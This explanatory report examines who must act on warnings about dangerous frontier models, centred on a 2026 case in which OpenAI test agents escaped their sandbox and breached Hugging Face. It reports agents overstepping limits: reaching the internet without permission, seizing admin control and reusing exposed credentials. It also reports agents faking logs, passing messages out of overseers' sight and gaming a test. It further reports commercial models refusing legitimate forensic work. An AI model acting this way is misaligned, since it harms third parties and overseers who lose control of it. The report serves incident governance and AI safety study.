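# Who must act on a warning about a dangerous AI model: developers, cloud hosts, deployers, evaluators and outside researchers

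## Who builds, hosts, deploys and tests a frontier model, and what each can see

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Companies train such models with very large amounts of data and computing power, and people use them to write, program, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. One company usually trains the model, but another may run it and sell access to it. Many more build it into products, and a few outside bodies test it. Any of these organisations, or someone who has never dealt with them, may be the first to find evidence that the model is dangerous. This finder often cannot fix the problem and often has no duty to tell those who can.

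Definitions of "frontier model" vary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats frontier models as the most capable "foundation models", the costly general-purpose models that power many other applications. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Legislators need a measurable criterion and often use the amount of computation used in training.

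### One model in one hospital

Suppose a developer, the company that trains and controls a model, sells its newest model through a cloud marketplace. The cloud host runs the model on its own computers, alongside models from the developer's competitors, and bills the customers. One customer is a hospital, which is a deployer, meaning a body that uses a model in a product or service. Its software team connects the model to patient records and gives it to staff as an assistant that summarises charts, drafts letters and can order scans. Before releasing the model, the developer let an evaluator, an outside testing body, examine it for a few days.

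The hospital is invented, but real health systems have similar arrangements. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford Medicine gave its staff 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek inside its own secure cloud, and then built a second system, ChatEHR, that gives a model a patient's whole record. Staff held 23,000 sessions with ChatEHR in the first three months. Banner Health has a platform based on Anthropic's Claude for more than 55,000 employees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up*, and Amazon offers members of its One Medical clinics an assistant that runs on Bedrock, Amazon's own hosting service. Amazon is both host and deployer in that case, because the roles describe what a company does with a given model and one company can have more than one role.

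The terms also vary between sources. EU law calls the developer of an AI system its "provider". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deployer" for the firms between developer and user that adapt a model, and would call the hospital a "user". It adds the recipient, here the patient, who feels the system's effects but had no part in producing them.

### What each party can see

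The developer holds the training records, its own test results and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Only the developer can retrain the model, unless it has released the weights for anyone to download. But it may be unable to see the model in use. Developers cannot enter the accounts in which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Where AWS keeps prompts (what customers send) and outputs to check for abuse, it does not share them with the developers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

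How much a developer can see depends on the contract. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic runs its Claude models itself on Microsoft's marketplace and reviews content that its safety systems flag. But Microsoft also offers zero data retention there for highly sensitive work. A hospital that accepts the offer protects its patients' privacy but leaves Anthropic no stored conversations to examine if something goes wrong.

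Full access to a model does not guarantee understanding it, either. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

The hospital knows the most about its own use of the model. Stanford's team keeps logs, collects complaints from clinicians and, for its fixed automated tasks, repeats a set of tests whenever a developer updates or retires a model, so that it can switch to another. The team estimated that each ChatEHR summary contained on average 0.73 statements with no support in the patient's record and 1.60 that contradicted it. This information is unusually good, but it covers only one hospital's tasks, so it can't show whether other customers have the same problems or how the model could respond to requests no doctor would make.

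Most deployers probably know less than Stanford. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that companies make to the US securities regulator. A company's filings had already named the relevant type of risk in 58% of cases where it had supplied the system, and in 24% of cases where it had only deployed one. The filings record what companies tell investors, which may be less than they know. One explanation the researchers offer for the gap is that deployers fall back on general warnings about defective products. Suppliers can also change a system without notifying deployers.

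Evaluators study the model closely, but for a short time. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access (the tester sends prompts and reads outputs), grey-box access (the tester also sees some of the model's internal workings) and white-box access (the tester sees all of them and can retrain the model). In January 2026 they found that evaluators often had only black-box access and only days to work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR, another evaluator, got deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw written reasoning. Even an evaluator who knows the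 model thoroughly would not know that this hospital had let it order scans.

An outside researcher has no contract with anyone and works with the product the public can buy. The table shows each party's usual position, assuming the host runs the model as Amazon does.

| Party | Can see | Can do | Usually cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training records, its own tests; customers' prompts and outputs only if the hosting contract allows | Retrain the model, tighten safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model | How the hospital connected the model to other systems; what happened to patients |
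| Cloud host | Account identity, payments, network traffic, some prompts and outputs | Block requests, suspend an account, stop selling the model | How the developer trained the model; what a customer did with the outputs |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Its own prompts, outputs and logs; staff complaints; effects on its patients | Cut the assistant's permissions, switch models, withdraw its product | Weaknesses the developer has kept to itself; other customers' experience |
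| Evaluator | Behaviour under test; sometimes written reasoning, internal workings and company documents | Warn the developer; publish, within its contract | Real customers' traffic; changes to the model after the test |
| Outside researcher | Outputs of the public product; published documents | Report the problem; publish | Who else has the problem; whether the developer already knows |
| Person harmed | The harm; perhaps traces on their own computers | Complain; defend their own systems; go to the police or the press | Which model was involved, if any, and whose account it ran under |

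Pooling this information would help, but Reed and colleagues point out that companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and may not realise they have created a risk at all. Some risks also arise only when one firm's model is combined with another firm's software, so neither firm could have found them alone. Ezell and colleagues say that after an AI agent (a model that acts through other software) has caused harm, an investigator needs logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. In the hospital's case, the developer has most of the documentation, the hospital has the tool settings, and the hospital and the host share the logs.

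People often notice problems that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The analysis covered production incidents generally, so it is only a rough guide to dangerous behaviour. Sidhu and colleagues add that some harms are so diffuse that only the people affected can reveal them.

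### Four kinds of finding

A dangerous capability is something harmful the model could do if someone misused it. An evaluator might find, for example, that the model can break into a practice network, a test that harms no one. Testers generally need the model without its safeguards to find such capabilities because, as Charnock and colleagues note, the safeguards on a released product can hide how capable the underlying model is. So the developer or an evaluator tends to find this evidence, while the hospital could use the model for years without seeing it.

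A safeguard flaw is a way around a model's protections. Outside researchers find many of these flaws because finding one may take only an ordinary account and some patience. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel see the central difficulty as a lack of shared information, since a flaw in one company's model is often present in others but a researcher may report it to only one developer. They want researchers to file standard reports that identify the system, describe the unsafe behaviour and explain how to reproduce it. They also favour coordinated disclosure, in which those who can fix a flaw hear of it first and the public hears after an agreed delay.

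Misuse depends on what a customer does with the model. For example, another of the host's customers might use the same model to write fraudulent invoices. The host knows whose account it is, and whoever monitors the prompts may detect the fraud as it develops. If each request looks harmless on its own, a firm that paid one of the invoices may be the first to notice.

The last kind is an unsafe action that the model took unprompted. The hospital's staff ask the assistant to clear up duplicate scan orders. Its own account has no permission to cancel anything, so it uses a doctor's login it found in a message, and some of the scans it cancels were not duplicates. Ezell and colleagues give a milder real example, in which an agent with access to a user's machine made changes nobody asked for and left the computer unusable. The deployer or the person harmed will usually see this kind of action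 first, unless the developer is testing or using its own agents. For example, OpenAI once read an agent's written reasoning and caught it planning to cheat on a coding test.

Brundage and colleagues likewise separate intentional misuse from unintended behaviour, a distinction that affects the remedy. Suspending an account stops a fraudster, but it doesn't stop a model that may use another doctor's login at the next hospital. Misuse and unintended behaviour can still look identical to a victim, whose records may show where an intrusion came from but not whether a person ordered it. Some cases also involve both. If a stranger hides instructions in an email and the hospital's assistant obeys them, the event involves a malicious person, a weak safeguard and an action the hospital never requested.

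Whether any of this counts as an "incident" depends on the definition. Sidhu and colleagues show that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. An alarming capability found in a test may be neither actual harm nor a near miss.

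### Able, obliged, permitted, told

Discussions of who is "responsible" for a dangerous model tend not to distinguish between who can act, who must act, who is allowed to speak about the danger and who is told about it.

A hospital can switch off its AI assistant in an afternoon, but that protects only its own patients, while the developer can change the model for everyone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues for handling some risks at the developer level, since otherwise every downstream firm would build overlapping safeguards.

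A warning has an owner when a person or body is obliged to assess it, act on it and answer for the result. Statutes create such duties for some events, with thresholds that differ from place to place. As a general principle, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each task to those with enough information or capability to act constructively, or with substantially more than others in the chain. In the case of the cancelled scans, the hospital has the information and the developer has the capability, so the principle seems to assign the task to both, and each could reasonably wait for the other. Reed and colleagues would keep the hospital primarily responsible and give the suppliers a share according to their knowledge and control. They also cite a stricter view, from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, that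 an accountable party needs knowledge and control at the same time, which nobody in the hospital's case has until someone passes on a message.

People who see a problem with a model may not be free to report it. Evaluators typically work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A hospital that deploys a model has to protect patients' confidentiality. Terms of service may forbid outside researchers from "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, so Longpre and Appel ask developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.

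Someone who finds a problem and is free to report it still needs somebody to report it to. Many companies offer researchers only an email address, according to Longpre and Appel. Few industries would consider that enough, and some have a neutral body that takes in safety reports but neither makes the product nor punishes the person reporting. Public filings do little to fill the gap. Of 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported 33 in their filings. But those filings are written for investors, and the sample leaves out companies that were not filing, including OpenAI, so the figure is weak evidence about warnings that companies pass to each other in private.

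For any warning, we need to establish who saw the danger, who could act, who had to, and who told whom and when. Suppose a patient notices the missing scan in March, and a clerk finds the doctor's login in the assistant's logs in April. The hospital can act, and it withdraws the assistant. It may have to report the harm to a health regulator, depending on where it is. The clerk tells the software team, who think the problem is a fault in their own settings and tell no one outside. In June the developer, which could have changed the model, is still selling it to other hospitals.

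## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: the victim raised the alarm without knowing the source

Hugging Face runs a website on which people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in its own research environment broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, could see, stop and announce the intrusion, but it could not tell which model was behind it or who was running that model. OpenAI had the evidence in its own records but did not connect it to the intrusion until 20 July.

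OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the main source for what the company knew and when. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that two METR staff and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent at OpenAI under agreed terms. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident. The only account of May and June, when a warning might have done the most good, is OpenAI's own, though the security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings on its behalf.

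### Six weeks of signs inside OpenAI

In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. As is usual in tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it puts on its products. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection. The agents could still reach a shared service that supplied them with software packages, JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself.

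The trouble started in training, before the July tests. In May, some agents could not finish their tasks because a file was missing or out of reach. They began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, although OpenAI intended them to work separately. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and saw agents going online without permission. OpenAI has not named the team, and its report does not record whom the team told.

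On 27 June a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and they kept it for another week.

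The agents then overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a full compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

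The leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had correctly identified it in June. Without that information, the leaders treated the problem as a broken server and repaired it. They had no particular reason to expect that agents would try to find each other again. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

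The report to JFrog was the only warning OpenAI is known to have sent outside the company before the intrusion. OpenAI had a procedure for such reports. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws it finds in other companies' software, and in some circumstances allows it to inform public bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, without the vendor's consent. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praised OpenAI for reporting its findings immediately. JFrog released a fix, protected its cloud customers directly and told customers who host Artifactory themselves to upgrade. OpenAI later reported more flaws that its agents had used.

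"Immediately" is fair if counted from 5 July, when responders found the compromise, but agents had been exploiting the flaw since 26 June. The subject of the warning matters more than its timing. JFrog could fix a flaw in Artifactory and tell its customers about it, but OpenAI had no equivalent procedure for telling others that its agents had cooperated to take over a server. It has since been adding one to its incident plan.

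### The intrusion, the notice and the customer enquiry

On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The intrusion began the next day, a Saturday. Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents that took part. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

Several of Hugging Face's security systems picked up signs of the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), but nothing combined those signs or raised their priority while the attack was spreading. The company's security team cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July.

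Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The company said it had reported the incident to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. It did not know which model the agents ran on. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI contacted the company about the attack.

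OpenAI stores data on Hugging Face, and on 17 July it contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected that data. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder, told Reuters that the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. Both accounts could be true, since nobody in the 17 July conversation knew that OpenAI's agents were involved.

Meanwhile the agents were still running. On 19 July they gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems, and a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03. Agents then read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, before responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI did not find the connection with Hugging Face until 20 July. It told Hugging Face the same day and made its role public on 21 July.

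The table shows the number of days from each event to the start of the intrusion on 11 July and to OpenAI's admission to Hugging Face on 20 July.

| Event in 2026 | Days until the intrusion began | Days until OpenAI told Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team sees the message board and forbidden internet use (about 26 May) | about 46 | about 55 |
| On-call staff trace an alert to ExploitGym (27 June) | 14 | 23 |
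| Responders find the compromise of Artifactory (5 July) | 6 | 15 |
| The intrusion ends (13 July) | – | 7 |
| Hugging Face publishes its notice (16 July) | – | 4 |
| A monitoring tool flags the agents again (19 July) | – | 1 |

Nothing published so far indicates that OpenAI stayed silent for 55 days about a known danger to Hugging Face. The team in May saw agents misbehaving, but there is no sign that it saw a threat to any particular company. Once OpenAI's responders suspected that their agents had attacked Hugging Face, they said so within the day. Almost all of the delay came from failing to recognise what had happened, so a reporting deadline that started only when OpenAI knew would not have started until 20 July.

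### Why Hugging Face could not name the model

The commands a model issues don't identify it. A victim sees only the commands, network addresses and accounts used, and in this intrusion nearly all of these led to somebody else. The agents worked from another company's customer account, which they had taken over. They passed instructions and results through public websites and logged in to Hugging Face with its own users' credentials.

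The speed and volume of the activity showed that an AI agent was behind the intrusion. Hugging Face could also see that the software steering the model resembled a tool for security research, but such software can usually run many different models, so this didn't identify the one in use. Its notice considered two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Neither was correct, because the model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, was responsible for a smaller part of the intrusion.

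Some clues did point towards the source. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets. Their names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. That would suggest that somebody running those tests was responsible, but not who. The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server was a better clue. Hugging Face also had that in its evidence by 20 July, though OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face found it. Anyone at OpenAI who ran the server would presumably have recognised the name at once.

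OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations after OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had found these Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It had also come across the same Organization 1 account and the Artifactory server's name. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference.

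This also explains two accounts that seemed to conflict in July. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Reuters reported that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's public notice, and an OpenAI spokeswoman complained of inaccuracies without listing them. The announcement gives OpenAI rather too much credit. According to the later technical report, OpenAI's own tool raised the alert that began its investigation, but the company needed Hugging Face's answer to learn what it was investigating.

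Even after the intrusion, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had evidence the other lacked. Hugging Face recovered logs from the machine the agents had used as a base, reconstructed about 17,600 actions, and inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' written reasoning, which only OpenAI had, and found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Hugging Face would probably never have learned this on its own.

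### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face needed AI to make sense of so many records. It first gave the logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating a break-in from someone planning one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

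Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't have to send logs containing stolen credentials outside the company. The analysis took hours, when it would normally take days. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and hardware to set up a large model during an emergency. A hospital or school in its place would have been much worse off.

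Hugging Face needed the analysis because a company has to know which credentials an intruder holds before it can replace them. According to noze, the agents had disguised much of what they took, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Even with GLM-5.2, some of the evidence stayed ambiguous. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, says Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because stray code from the test looked just like real malicious software. Lee helped write a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed.

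Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need one, but it did not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to models with fewer restrictions. That should help Hugging Face if it is attacked again, but the next victim may not have joined such a programme in time.

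### The other accounts

Hugging Face was the main victim but not the only one. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. The models used one of the four accounts as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two.

One service was Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed to Seetharaman, Satter and Cai (2026) that the agent had used a system that a Modal customer had left open to anyone on the internet, but stressed that Modal's own platform was intact. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the system belonged to CyberGym, the project that helped to create the ExploitGym test. The agents were taking that test when they took over the system, but the people who maintain ExploitGym had no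 role in how OpenAI ran it.

The other service that OpenAI describes in detail, Organization 1, is still anonymous. The agents stored stolen credentials and attack files in a user's account there from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the organisation beyond the use of that account.

OpenAI said in its July update that it would continue to notify the owners of these services directly. It did not say whether it was also notifying the people whose accounts the agents had used, who can have quite different interests from the service owners. Modal could truthfully say that nobody had broken into Modal, even though its customer had lost control of a running system. If only the service is notified, the account holder depends on it to pass the message on. The technical report gives the exact date of the first notice to JFrog but no date for any notice to Modal, Organization 1 or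 their users.

### When a warning would have helped

If OpenAI had been required to pass on what its staff knew, that might have protected Hugging Face, but it depends a great deal on when the warning came and who received it.

In late May, a warning would have been most useful to someone inside OpenAI. By Willison's timeline, the model that later led the attack began training on 11 June, about two weeks after the internal team's observation. The message board and the route to the internet were both open while it trained, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. If the team's observation had reached someone who closed both, the model would have had less practice at escaping. This was the earliest chance for a warning to change events and perhaps the most valuable, but it is also the hardest to be sure about, because agents had improvised in similar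 ways elsewhere in training.

A warning to Hugging Face in May is harder to imagine. On 26 May, agents used six exposed Hugging Face credentials and set up a relay on its site. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July intrusion, and nothing it has published shows that anyone noticed at the time. If somebody had followed up the forbidden internet use and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had about six weeks to look for other leaked credentials. It still would not have known about the weaknesses in its data processing that the agents later exploited.

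Stopping the run on 27 June would have cut off the agents' access to Artifactory a week earlier. I think the evidence of 8 July suggests that this alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI interrupted its tests on 5 July and the agents escaped again almost as soon as it resumed them.

 The pause needed to come with the knowledge of what the agents had been doing.

That makes the restart of 7 July the best opportunity. By then people at OpenAI had seen the message board, the internet access, the scanning and the compromised server, but no one person seems to have known about all of it. If a rule had required someone to collect such reports and approve any restart, that person would have had them all four days before the intrusion. OpenAI could also have taken the step then that it took on 20 July, when it blocked its agents' access to Artifactory. It later removed the service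 from that research environment.

OpenAI could have given Hugging Face a specific warning only between 8 July, when agents began asking each other for material from Hugging Face's site, and the early hours of 11 July. A warning on 10 July listing the 14 exposed credentials would have let Hugging Face cancel them before the agents used them to get in, but no one at OpenAI was reading the agents' messages. A duty to warn covers only what people know, so it would have achieved nothing in those three days without a duty to monitor the agents as well. OpenAI now monitors agents' written reasoning and estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

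A warning after 13 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face from the intrusion, but it could have shortened the search for the attacker and might also have protected OpenAI. If Hugging Face already had the Artifactory server's name on 17 July and had shared it with the customer who called that day, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before the agents took over part of its cloud.

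The warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. ExploitGym is supposed to produce attacks, so an alert about an agent attacking something is less surprising there than it would be elsewhere. Reuters also reported that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that staff struggle to keep up with the data. These are decent reasons for missing the significance of a few notes in May. They are a weaker excuse for 27 June, when staff investigated, correctly worked out what the agents were doing, and let them continue.

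OpenAI's technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should" have. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so the new rule would have stopped the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The revised plan will also set out who decides whether to notify affected outsiders "where appropriate", which leaves that judgement with OpenAI.

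## Which laws required anyone to report the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI probably had a duty to report the intrusion to the European Union's AI Office, and it did so. In California, where OpenAI is based, state officials concluded that the company had no duty to tell them. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that had not yet taken effect, and there was no general federal duty to report. None of these laws would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face.

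### California: the right kind of event, too little harm

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first US law of its kind. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the model is on sale. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

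Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

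A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

The Hugging Face agents did both. But they hurt nobody, and nothing published suggests damage near a billion dollars. That rules out everything on the list except deception.

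California's AI law excludes evaluations only in its deception clause, and only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. A test in which a model killed someone would still be reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion doesn't cover ExploitGym, which tests hacking.

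The agents arguably deceived OpenAI. They faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that drew on METR's investigation, and they passed messages through a service that OpenAI had provided for something else. It is harder to settle whether this demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", because SB 53 contains no criteria for judging that. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered, which looks like evidence of such a risk, but they were seeking the answers to a test, and the damage was limited.

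Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the METR team published their findings 16 days later, so most of the public evidence of deception came out after the hearing. Cal OES later defended that conclusion to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address the deception clause.

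If the state had taken the opposite view, the deadline for a report would have depended on when the 15 days started. If they had started on 27 June, when on-call staff traced the network scanning to ExploitGym, the deadline would have been 12 July, the day after the intrusion began. If they had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, the deadline would have fallen two weeks after OpenAI's public disclosure. A report would have been due well before the attack, on about 10 June, only if the 15 days had started with the team's observation in late May.

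Even that report might have changed little. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 doesn't require it to warn a company in danger. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first annual summary, with names removed, is due in 2027.

Members of the public can also report incidents, through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Under SB 53, a report has to include the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a frontier model. Hugging Face could have tried to file one on 16 July, but it would have struggled to provide this information because it did not know whose model it was dealing with. Cal OES must read reports from developers but only "may" read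 those from the public.

Other provisions of SB 53 might matter more to OpenAI than the reporting rule. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. About every three months, they must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the intrusion. He could in principle seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each breach of these duties, even if the intrusion was not reportable. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly committee that held it, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

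### New York and Illinois: a shorter deadline for the same events

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so an identical intrusion after that date would raise the same doubt about deception and fail the other tests in the same way.

New York's deadline is much shorter. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough facts to form a reasonable belief that it has. The second trigger means a company can't delay its report by putting off a conclusion. But it leaves open whether a company has "learned" something that only one of its teams knows. This matters for OpenAI, where staff knew things in May and June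 that the leaders of the July response did not. If New York's courts combined what different employees know, the 72 hours could start long before any manager understood the problem.

The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which opened its portal for developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The public may also report there once the law is in force. As in California, the reports are exempt from public records law. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

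The legislature had first passed a broader law. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, describes a version in which a "safety incident" included an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. Both happened in July. OpenAI could still have argued that the intrusion did not suggest a risk of critical harm, but it would have had a much weaker case for not reporting it. The amendment replaced this wording with California's and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

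Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before the intrusion. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers will have 72 hours to report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the definitions are close to those of California and New York, and that the main additions are compulsory independent audits and stronger internal channels for whistleblowers. An auditor might have asked why agents were using a package server to post messages, but the same events would not have met the law's threshold for reporting.

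### The European Union: a duty with uncertain edges

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable ones. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of these models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

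The fixed reporting deadlines for these models come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, and not from Article 55, which sets none. Signatories promise an initial report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act's own fixed deadlines, in Article 73, apply to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

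The code's five-day period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI became aware on 20 July, so the period would have ended on 25 July.

OpenAI did report the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Whether the Act required it to do so depends on whether the intrusion was a "serious incident". Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, summarises this as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Property damage fits best, because Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. But the Act does not quantify "serious", and Euractiv notes that the severity needed to trigger the duty is not entirely clear.

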